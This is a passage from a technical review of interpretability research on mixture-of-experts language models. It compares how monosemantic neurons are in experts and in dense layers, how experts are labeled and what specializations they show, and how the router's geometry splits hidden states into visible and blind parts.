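| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 4.72 million | 6,144 | 78 | 0.95 |

These are accuracies rather than F1 scores, and real probes differ a lot in quality, so luck probably matters less than the table suggests. But luck alone ranks MoE models above dense ones and sparser models above less sparse ones, as in both comparisons, which is a reason to doubt the trend with routing sparsity in particular.

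The filter can also unbalance the classes, which affects F1. The method section describes balancing the tokens before the filter but doesn't mention rebalancing them afterwards. A probe that ignores the neuron and flags every token has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share $p$ of tokens that have the concept, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.67 with balanced classes, but 0.95 if 90 percent of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept.

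Some of the selectivity comes from the router, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge when they call it an initial coarse filter. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX subscripts and Python list indices would look polysemantic in a dense model. With the same weights, it would look monosemantic in an expert that receives LaTeX but no Python. This can reasonably be counted as a real benefit, since the Python tokens never reach the neuron. But because the effect depends on the router as well as the neuron, it doesn't show that training made the neurons themselves more selective.

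Finally, a neuron with a high score may still respond to other concepts, because the score only measures how well the neuron separates the concept from the other tokens in the sample. A neuron that is active on subscripts and on Korean text gets a perfect score for subscripts if the sample contains no Korean.

Several controls would help, and most of them are cheap:

- Choose the best expert and layer on one set of tokens and report the score on another, with test sets of equal size for all models.
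- Rebalance the classes after the filter. Alternatively, report AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random token with the concept above a random token without it, which doesn't depend on class balance.
- Test the dense model on exactly the tokens that the winning expert received. Also test the expert's neurons on all tokens, counting their activation as zero whenever the expert doesn't run.
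- Search equal numbers of neurons in both models, in groups of equal size.
- In models with a shared expert, which is always active like a dense layer, compare its neurons with those of the routed experts.

Attributing the trend to routing sparsity would also require training models that differ only in $k/N$. Mixtral and Qwen3 come from different developers, Mixtral's experts are almost 19 times as wide as Qwen3's, and the study ran Mixtral at reduced numerical precision.

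We think the direction of the result is probably right, because the superposition argument predicts it and the comparison of the dense toy network with 4 experts supports it. The size of the advantage is still unknown.

### Dense neurons as a better basis than expected

How much routing can help depends on how hard neurons in dense models are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. If so, researchers may have given up on interpreting neurons too early.

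Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked into why. A neuron in a current model multiplies two quantities, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two cases respond to different input directions. Unlike most earlier work, Shabalin and Piotrowski count the two cases as separate units and keep only the 50 or so strongest activations in a layer for each token.

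With these changes, the best single dense neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature on 113 classification tasks in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average AUC was 0.883 for neurons and 0.843 for the transcoder. Many transcoder features were also near-copies of neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the later layers of most of the 13 transcoders studied, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They were also the features most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

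Dense neurons are harder to interpret, though, when their weaker activations are included. In one test, a language model saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to match a new excerpt to the right unit. It was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range. Early layers also looked more mixed than late ones.

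An example from Gemma 3 4B illustrates the remaining polysemanticity. When the researchers gave the model the Russian word for "red" to translate, three neurons in layer 22 were active, and no neuron in that layer stood for red alone. One of the three responds to "red" and "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to pieces of text that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". "Red" is roughly what they have in common. A transcoder had combined such neurons into a feature that responds specifically to "red".

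### Word pairs in a mixture-of-experts model

The same study includes a small comparison with an MoE model. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched a model's first six layers for single neurons that detect them. The task was hard because the examples without the pair still contained one of its two words.

Probes on dense neurons scored well, with an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that most activated each chosen neuron contained the right pair in only 0.0 percent of cases in Gemma 3 4B and 0.6 percent in Qwen3 4B. The neurons carried information about the pairs but were not detectors for them. This is direct evidence that a high probing score does not establish that a neuron is monosemantic, and it also applies to the probes of Herbst and colleagues.

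The rate was 20.1 percent for the routed neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model that runs 8 of 128 experts per token. That is close to the 21.7 percent the researchers got from a transcoder for Qwen3 4B, but far below the 75.6 percent from the one for Gemma 3 4B. The rate was 0.9 percent for a second group of neurons in the same MoE model, apparently those of the shared expert.

This could be an effect of routing or of the much larger number of neurons in MoE models, which Shabalin and Piotrowski point out. In the first six layers, Gemma 4 has about 541,000 routed neurons, while each of the two dense models has around 60,000. Per 10,000 neurons, the routed neurons still have more matched pairs (5.6) than Qwen3 4B (1.5) or Gemma 3 4B (none). But the apparent shared expert, with 12,700 neurons, has about 10.7 per 10,000, which routing can't explain. That group has only 13 or 14 matches, so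 none of these rates deserves much weight. The comparison does show that MoE models can have single neurons for narrow concepts where the tested dense models have none.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also inspected a handful of attribution graphs by hand for two Qwen MoE models, with 256 and 512 experts per layer. An attribution graph maps the internal units that influenced an output and how strongly they did so. In many layers one expert dominated, and its active neurons had similar themes. However, the features that mattered seemed to be combinations of a few neurons within that expert, much as with "red" in the dense model. They take this as a tentative sign that experts remain polysemantic inside.

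They then measured how concentrated influence was among the experts in Gemma 4 over 23 short prompts. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one expert has nearly all of it. The average within a layer was 0.92. It would have been 0.62 if the eight active experts had shared the influence of each token equally. In most layers, the shared expert had at least as much influence as all the routed experts combined, although this may be partly an artifact of how such graphs assign influence.

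In the two Qwen models, the shared expert's neurons looked largely polysemantic. This fits the superposition argument, since the pressure to reuse neurons is the same in a shared expert as in a dense layer. If much of the computation goes through a shared expert, routing leaves a large part of the model as hard to interpret as a dense one, even if neurons in the routed experts respond to fewer concepts.

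Having many neurons may help interpretability, regardless of how many concepts each one responds to. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features, which is about two per neuron, or one for each sign. An ideal transcoder of that width might return the neurons themselves. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on this layer reproduced only 26 percent of the neurons, or 44 percent when training started from the neurons' own directions. They recommend working directly with the neurons in MoE models.

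### The reassessment of dense neurons in late 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons, an idea Cammarata had helped popularize. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" had one main job, according to the central estimate quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, the same division that Shabalin and Piotrowski use. Another 7 percent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

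Much of the argument is about what counts as one concept. A well-known neuron in an early image model responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that it detects pointed, V-shaped contours, which both images contain. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. In a language model, one neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and from there to "do it yourself". On this account, neurons gain new uses by extending old ones, so their uses are related even when the relation is hard to see.

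Whether a neuron counts as having one meaning depends on the tools and criteria used. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. With current AI tools, about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model appeared to have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, so the difference comes entirely from the method and the standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning gives a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination.

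*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. That alone doesn't rule out superposition, because a neuron shared by features that seldom occur together would also contribute only one of them at a time.

If Cammarata's figures are about right, 90 percent of dense units already respond mainly to one concept. An MoE model could then raise that share by at most 10 percentage points, which leaves much less room for improvement than supporters of routing assumed. Nanda's stricter standard would leave more room. Under either standard, the probing results no longer support a simple contrast between dense neurons that respond to many concepts and expert neurons that respond to one.

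The two sets of findings can both be true. Cammarata tests whether a neuron responds to a single concept, while Herbst and colleagues test whether any neuron tracks a given concept. A neuron that responds only to pointed shapes would pass the first test but would be a poor detector of cat faces. Likewise, a dense model might have mostly single-purpose neurons but none specifically for LaTeX subscripts. A model with ten times as many neurons can divide its concepts more finely, so it is more likely to have a neuron for any given concept that a researcher tests. The MoE advantage may therefore be mainly that more concepts have their own neuron, which the word pairs also suggest.

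Coverage would still be useful because someone looking for a particular concept would be more likely to find a neuron for it, though they would have many more neurons to search. But coverage comes from the number of neurons, so a much wider dense model might offer the same coverage while using more computation.

A direct test would audit Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which come from the same family and have similar total sizes, using the same tools and definition of a job. If the expert neurons also come out near 90 percent, routing has increased the number of neurons without making them respond to fewer concepts. The auditors should judge each expert's neurons both on all text and only on the tokens that reach them, and report both figures, since the difference would show how much of the sorting the router does.

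## What a single expert does

Even if each neuron in an expert is easy to interpret, the expert as a whole may not be. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, unites the tokens that an expert processes. The main candidates are:

- a broad domain, such as biology or computer code
- a type of token, such as auxiliary verbs or punctuation marks, whatever the text is about
- a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX
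- a bundle of unrelated features, such as injuries and electronic components
- nothing beyond the geometry of hidden states (the vectors that the router reads), so that tokens with similar vectors share experts but the groups need not match any human category

The evidence conflicts partly because some studies record which tokens the router sends to an expert, while others examine what the expert adds to the residual stream.

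### Topics, tokens and word meanings

The first reports on large open models gave mixed results. In 2024, Mixtral's developers compared how often their experts ran on sources such as scientific papers and computer code, and found no obvious pattern by topic. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenMoE's developers, also in 2024, found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task, only signs that experts favored particular tokens, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs. OLMoE's developers reported clearer patterns by domain and vocabulary, according to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026).

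Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute both negative results to training. They think Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of a dense model's layers, and that OpenMoE was trained too little. The unit of routing may also matter. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which routing each token separately often produced experts that specialized in shallow syntactic features, while routing whole sequences encouraged specialization by topic.

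Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model with 32 experts per layer, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means no preference. If a source made up 5 percent of the text but all of an expert's tokens, its ratio would be 20. Some experts had high ratios for GitHub code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) likewise reports a "standing committee" of experts that stays active whatever the domain, so broad domains describe a few experts at best.

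Token types explain more, though how much depends on the model. When Lasy and colleagues predicted which tokens would be routed to an expert from the current token alone, the average F1 was 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE but only 0.30 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Including the previous token raised these figures to 0.63 and 0.36. The rest must come from wider context, which attention has already mixed into the router's input vector. For example, Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a passage about code. The two uses went to mostly the same experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b but shared fewer in later layers.

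Olson and colleagues tested the role of meaning directly. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in context, and counted how many selected experts the two sentences had in common. Because the models differ in size, they corrected for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

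Two random draws of $k$ from $N$ experts share $k^2/N$ experts on average. That is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256, and 0.5 for Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8.

In all three models, sentences that used a word in the same sense shared more experts than sentences that used it in different senses. The difference was largest in the middle layers and grew with model size, so even Mixtral's routing depends on more than the token. But two sentences that use "bank" for a lender probably also share a topic, so the test can't separate the effect of the word's meaning from that of its surroundings. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest effect, but Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why, since that model has far more experts and its developers trained it differently.

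They also conclude that DeepSeek-R1's experts specialize by pattern of thought, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained an SAE on the model's reasoning during one simulated science task, and found that tokens that activate the same feature, such as "hypothesis" and "analyzing", tend to go to the same experts. But experts 15 and 89 are among the top five for every token listed under "hypothesis" and for most tokens listed under "work", "consider" and "approach", so the router may simply choose them often, whatever the feature.

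### Labels from an expert's strongest contributions

Herbst and colleagues argue for narrow tasks. Because a selected expert can have almost no effect, they measured its contribution to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|_2$, which is the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight. They then labeled each expert as follows:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of varied text, in snippets of 32 tokens.
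2. Score each snippet by the expert's largest contribution to any token in it, and keep the 40 highest-scoring snippets.
3. Show 20 of them to a language model, with the expert's tokens highlighted and the next tokens that its output most favors at its strongest points. Ask for a one-sentence description of the expert's role.
4. Give a second language model the description, 10 of the remaining snippets, and 10 snippets on which other experts in the layer were active. Ask which ones fit.

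The study covered about 1,100 experts in selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3, the model with the sparsest routing, often scored above 0.9.

The labels describe very different kinds of work. An expert in layer 1 of OLMoE completes chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine". One in ERNIE continues phrases after "and" or "or". Another OLMoE expert handles patents and legal citations, which is close to a subject domain, and one in the last layer closes LaTeX brackets. A few are very specific, such as a Qwen3 expert for Iranian provinces, counties and districts and an OLMoE expert for the rules of role-playing games.

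Labels that failed were mostly too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 examples. The expert also completes file paths and words such as "Answers" and "jungle". Every snippet that matched the label belonged to the expert, but only 30 percent of the expert's test snippets matched the label.

To test whether labels predict an expert's effects, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from the label alone. Each sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, and ranked the experts in a layer by direct logit attribution to the target. In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or among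 the top eight. In 80 percent of cases, the router did not select the labeled expert on sentences written for other experts.

Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts, so random routing would leave any given expert out 87.5 percent of the time, and an absence rate of 80 percent is no sign of selectivity. Because only eight experts run, any of them that raises the target's logit at all is automatically in the top eight. It is more telling that the router regularly selected the expert on sentences written from its label. This supports using labels to find text that activates an expert, but it doesn't establish what would happen without the expert, because attribution leaves out indirect effects and nobody removed the expert to test this.

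### A measure that favors narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues also compared narrow tasks with broad domains without using labels. They grouped the vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters of tokens with similar vectors in the model's output matrix. For each expert they computed $P_i$, the share of its tokens in each cluster, and compared it with the layer's average $Q_L$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

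$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q_L \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q_L),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$. The score is 0 if the expert's mix of tokens matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no cluster in common. Herbst and colleagues subtracted the score that an expert with randomly drawn tokens would get. They applied the measure both to the tokens an expert receives and to the tokens its output promotes.

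The LaTeX expert's inputs scored between 0.01 and 0.07 at every cluster size, so it receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens. Its output score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. Late layers as a whole had the same pattern, with much higher output scores for fine clusters than for coarse ones. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong quantitative support for the view that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

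However, the measure tends to rise with finer clusters for any expert. Suppose a vocabulary has four equally common tokens, two about medicine and two about law, and an expert promotes one of each, equally often. The expert scores 0 with one cluster per topic, because it matches the average, but 0.31 with one cluster per token. Splitting clusters can never lower the divergence, so an expert for all of biology would also score higher with 5,000 clusters than with the 10 larger ones they came from. The study computed each clustering separately, so this rule holds only approximately there. Subtracting the random score corrects for small samples but not for the effect of finer clusters.

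The coarse clusters are also not topics. The published example from the set of 10 is "subword stems", and economic terms first appear in the examples from the set of 1,000, so a biology expert could get a low score at the coarse level too. Comparing an expert's inputs with its outputs is more reliable because it uses the same clusters for both. That comparison supports describing some late experts by what they promote rather than what they receive.

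### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's topics are related and form one coherent domain. Lasy and colleagues favor the superposed specialisation hypothesis, in which the topics are unrelated.

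One of their two reasons for expecting an expert to handle unrelated topics is that topics that rarely occur together, such as bruises and resistors, can share the expert's neurons with little interference. The hopeful argument about neurons depends instead on the router sending such topics to different experts.

The other reason is load balancing. The balancing term penalizes uneven traffic, so if a training batch contains text on only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over all the experts. This effect depends on small batches. OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens must contain many topics, so load balancing is a weak explanation there unless the training code balances smaller portions of each batch separately.

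To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the SAE features that cause the router to select an expert. They defined a routing margin, the expert's score minus the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the earlier toy layer, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two active experts, B has a margin of 1 − 0 = 1 and C has a margin of 0 − 1 = −1. An expert runs when its margin is positive. The estimated contribution of feature $f$ to expert $i$'s margin is

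$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla_x m_i(x),$$

the feature's activation $z_f$ times the rate at which its direction $d_f$ raises the margin $m_i$. They ranked features by how much larger their positive contributions were on tokens that went to the expert than on other tokens, and allowed each feature to belong to only one expert.

They then took each expert's top 20 features, had a language model describe each one, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If features were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, an expert's 20 features would fall into an average of $50\,(1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$ clusters. The measured averages were 11.3 clusters per expert for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE.

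These figures rule out the simplest kind of domain expert, one whose features all fall in a single cluster. That is a strict requirement, since a medical expert might well have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. The figures also don't support the strong form of the interference argument. If training favored combining unlike topics, the cluster count should be at least as high as chance, but it is lower, which suggests that experts group related features to some extent. However, real clusters differ in size, which lowers the count expected by chance. Shuffling the features among the experts and recounting would give a fairer baseline.

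Lasy and colleagues' other evidence is less decisive. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a probe predicted routing with an F1 of only 0.28 when given each token's most active feature, but 0.79 when given 128 features. Routing therefore depends on many features, but a coherent domain could also consist of many features.

### Explaining the router with features

RouterInterp, their method for describing experts, has three stages:

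1. Identify the 45 features that best explain why the router selects the expert.
2. For each feature, collect passages where it is active and the expert runs, and passages where it is active and the expert does not run.
3. Give both sets to a language model, which writes one description that merges similar features and keeps distinct ones apart.

A randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b was described as running on four kinds of text: words for injuries such as "bruised", technical and structured writing, the ends of brand names, and mentions of electronic components such as diodes. No short phrase covers all four, but the list could still be useful.

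A second language model then used each description to predict whether the expert would run in new passages. For gpt-oss-20b, the predictions had an average F1 score of 0.49, against 0.30 for a lookup of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert. For OLMoE, the figures were 0.60 and 0.34. In a check on 150 examples, the scoring model agreed with human raters 86 percent of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

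The benefit seems to come from grouping the evidence by feature. A language model's descriptions were too narrow when it summarized frequent token pairs instead, and too broad when it read whole passages without features. Both versions scored about 0.42.

An average of 0.49 also leaves much of the routing unexplained. The descriptions covered 64 percent of the passages where an expert ran, and the expert ran in a little under half of the passages they picked out. They are accurate enough to suggest what an expert is for, but not to predict which individual tokens it will process.

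Even if single experts mix unrelated features, combinations of experts may be specific. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) cites a finding that expert paths across several layers respond to a single meaning, even though single experts do not.

### Why one study scores 0.8 and another 0.5

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are coherent, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that they are not. Both studies include OLMoE, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, but their tests differ in almost every other respect.

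| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the description should cover | The expert's strongest contributions | All tokens that the router sends to the expert |
| Positive examples | 10, from the expert's 40 strongest snippets | 15, from any passage where the expert runs |
| Negative examples | 10, from other experts' snippets | 85, from passages where the expert never runs |
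| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Typical F1 | Above 0.8 | 0.49 (gpt-oss-20b), 0.60 (OLMoE) |

The balance of positive and negative examples alone has a large effect on F1. If a scorer accepts a description for 80 percent of positive examples and 20 percent of negative ones, 10 of each give 8 correct matches and 2 false ones, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the same description gets 12 correct matches and 17 false ones, and F1 falls to 0.55 although the description is no worse. RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b would correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.7 if the examples were balanced.

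Balance doesn't explain everything. Lasy and colleagues also applied their own test to Herbst and colleagues' labeling method, which scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19 percent of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The scorer was stricter, requiring a match in context rather than a shared word, but the choice of positive examples probably matters more.

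If tokens were routed evenly, each OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues used. They label each expert from the 40 snippets where it contributes most strongly, and they take the positive test examples from the same 40. Extreme examples tend to resemble one another, so they are easier to describe than everything the expert receives. If an expert contributed strongly to text about role-playing games and weakly to thousands of other things, the label "role-playing games" would fit its strongest contributions but poorly describe the full range of tokens it receives.

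Which description is more useful depends on the combined size of the weaker contributions. Herbst and colleagues' labels would describe most of an expert's total contribution if the strongest 1 percent of tokens accounted for most of it, but would miss nearly all of it if those tokens accounted for only 5 percent. Neither study reports this share. A test that sampled positive examples in proportion to the size of the contribution would fall between the two existing tests and would probably be more informative than either.

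### The features an expert writes

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions over 1.5 billion tokens instead of a few peaks. They trained SAEs on the combined output of an MoE layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum, the activation of each active feature splits exactly into a part from each expert:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i\; w \cdot E_i(x) + b,$$

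where $w$ is the direction that the SAE uses to detect the feature and $b$ is a constant. They kept the positive parts and calculated each expert's average share of each feature.

The shares were more concentrated than the routing weights. In layer 30, the largest routing weight averaged 0.23, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 percent of its activation on average. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if its share, averaged over the text, is at least 20 percent. In layer 30, 62 percent of the roughly one million features had exactly one dominant expert.

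A language model then described up to 2,000 of each expert's dominated features. For one expert, 87 percent of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 2 percent for features drawn from other experts. Other experts' descriptions mostly concerned front-end web code (79 percent), geometry (78 percent), or arithmetic and polynomials (59 percent). These topics are narrower than "code" or "mathematics" but broader than a task such as closing a bracket. Expert 72 had two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical fitness, much as Lasy and colleagues would predict.

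That expert also shows why counting tokens can mislead. The tokens it receives most are words like "the" and "of". But one of its features is active only on the "less than or equal" sign in the loop condition of a binary search, and a token count would record the sign without that context.

Of the 128 experts in layer 30, 28 had labels related to computing, 21 to text form (such as punctuation and document structure), and 20 to mathematics and reasoning. The labels of the rest fell into eight smaller groups. One layer can evidently contain both experts for subfields and experts for types of token, so the early reports may each have been partly right.

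The study counts every feature once, however often it is active. An expert could have mostly Java features and still process mostly other text, so the results don't contradict RouterInterp's. The percentages cover only four experts, and nobody has counted how many of the 128 have a single theme. Qwen3 has more and smaller experts than OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b, which could make its experts more coherent.

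The two studies also use different features: RouterInterp uses those that influence the router, while Zhuo and colleagues use those in the experts' outputs. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group inputs that need similar processing rather than inputs with similar content. If so, an expert's outputs could look coherent even when its inputs do not, as with the LaTeX expert.

### Domains spread over mixed experts

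In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest how domain patterns can exist even when individual experts are mixed. In six models, they ranked the neurons of all routed experts in a layer by the size of their contributions to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text or code, and kept the top 6.25 percent for each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

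Depending on the model, 13 to 23 percent of experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that ranked highly for a given domain and no other, and the router sent these experts more of that domain's tokens. But the same experts also held neurons for other domains. Zhou and colleagues conclude that domains are real groupings of neurons that span multiple experts. This would explain why some experts can receive more of a domain's tokens even though no expert is dedicated to that domain.

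The top neurons varied with the format of the text as well as its domain. Generated answers and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35 percent of their top neurons on average, so a set of "medical" neurons identified from multiple-choice questions may not apply to medical conversation.

### Routing as geometry

Wang and colleagues argue that specialization comes from the hidden states, not the router. Their first proposition is that similar hidden states produce similar router scores. The router multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix, so a small difference between hidden states can produce only a limited difference in scores. They tighten this limit by considering mainly the directions in which hidden states vary, and confirm the pattern in five models.

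The reverse doesn't hold, because tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores in their measurements. They call similar hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use in the abstract, but their data support only "sufficient". Even that is approximate, because a tiny change in a score can swap one expert for another.

According to the second proposition, load balancing keeps any component shared by all hidden states from affecting which experts the router selects. Such a component would push every token toward the same experts if it raised some experts' scores more than others'. The balancing term penalizes this, so training leads the router to give the component the same score for every expert. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers while router scores do not, which fits the proposition.

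This may also explain a 2025 experiment, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which balancing over small batches removed specialization by topic. Texts in a small batch have more in common, and what they share changes from batch to batch, so the router can't settle on informative directions. Lasy and colleagues' balancing argument leads to much the same prediction.

Neither proposition rules out the other candidate answers. A direction in the space of hidden states can represent LaTeX or Java, and a router that uses such directions will appear to route by subject. Wang and colleagues therefore add three experiments to argue that the geometry often doesn't match human categories.

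In the first, they took solutions that 60 models wrote for 30 competition mathematics problems and compared which experts processed them in three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the traffic. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more.

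The source of a solution therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. This is evidence against experts specializing in particular mathematical topics, but not against their specializing in narrow tasks, since two authors who format and phrase their work differently require different operations. The 60 percent overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how long the lists were. If each list contained three quarters of the experts, two random lists would also overlap by 60 percent.

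The other experiments compared prompts with generated text. In Ling-mini, pairs of related questions used nearly the same experts while the model read them. Once it began to answer, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged, and the prompts did not predict which. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and a passage about Wimbledon used the same experts. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers barely affected predictions on prompts, but made predictions considerably worse once the text included the model's answers. The effect shrank without the model's chat format and did not appear in a version of ERNIE, so it may be particular to models like gpt-oss.

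Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialization is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, a long-standing open problem even for dense models. That seems too strong as a claim about routing. Predicting which experts run requires only the router's scores, which in gpt-oss-20b are 32 numbers per layer. In layer 12 of that model, SAE features predicted routing with an F1 of 0.73. But explaining why a token has those scores, or what the experts do with the hidden states, does require an account of the hidden states.

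Their results on generated text are a more immediate problem for expert labels. Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. both used the Pile, a collection of existing text such as web pages, papers and code. Like SAEs trained only on pre-training text, these labels may therefore miss what an expert does when the model generates its own answers.

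## What sequences of experts reveal

Each token passes through experts in many layers, so its sequence of experts, or expert path, could reveal its role even if no single expert does. Suppose one expert processes clock times and prices, and an expert in the next layer processes clock times and recipes. A token that passes through both is probably part of a clock time. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that MoE models generally work this way, and that the expert path is therefore the natural unit of interpretation.

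### What the router can and cannot read

Their argument starts from the fact that the router is linear. It multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $R$ that has one row for each expert, so any part of $h$ that is perpendicular to all the rows has no effect on the scores. The vector therefore splits exactly into a visible part and a blind part:

$$h^{\text{vis}} = P h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = (I - P)\,h, \qquad P = V V^{\top}.$$

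The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space of $R$. They come from a singular value decomposition of $R$, so the split into $h^{\text{vis}}$ and $h^{\text{blind}}$ requires no training. Since $R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$, the scores depend only on $h^{\text{vis}}$.

In a two-dimensional example, two experts have the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Both rows lie on one line, so $V$ has a single column, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and every entry of $P$ is 1/2. The vector $h = (3, 1)$ then has the visible part $(2, 2)$ and the blind part $(1, -1)$. Both $h$ and its visible part give the experts scores of 4 and −4. The vector $(5, -1)$ also has the visible part $(2, 2)$, so the router gives it the same scores as $(3, 1)$, but the experts can still distinguish the two because they receive the whole vector.

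In real models, the visible part is small because it has at most one dimension per expert. This limits it to 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content", but the experts process both.

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that even within the visible part, a change that raises every expert's score by the same amount affects neither the selection nor the weights. They remove that direction as well, and the remaining dimensions still reproduce the model's choice of experts exactly.

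### What each part predicts

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and 32 to 128 experts per layer, using about 2 million tokens of web text. They trained probes on each part to predict the token's top-1 (highest-scoring) expert in the same layer and the next.

| Part of the vector | Top expert in this layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
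| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

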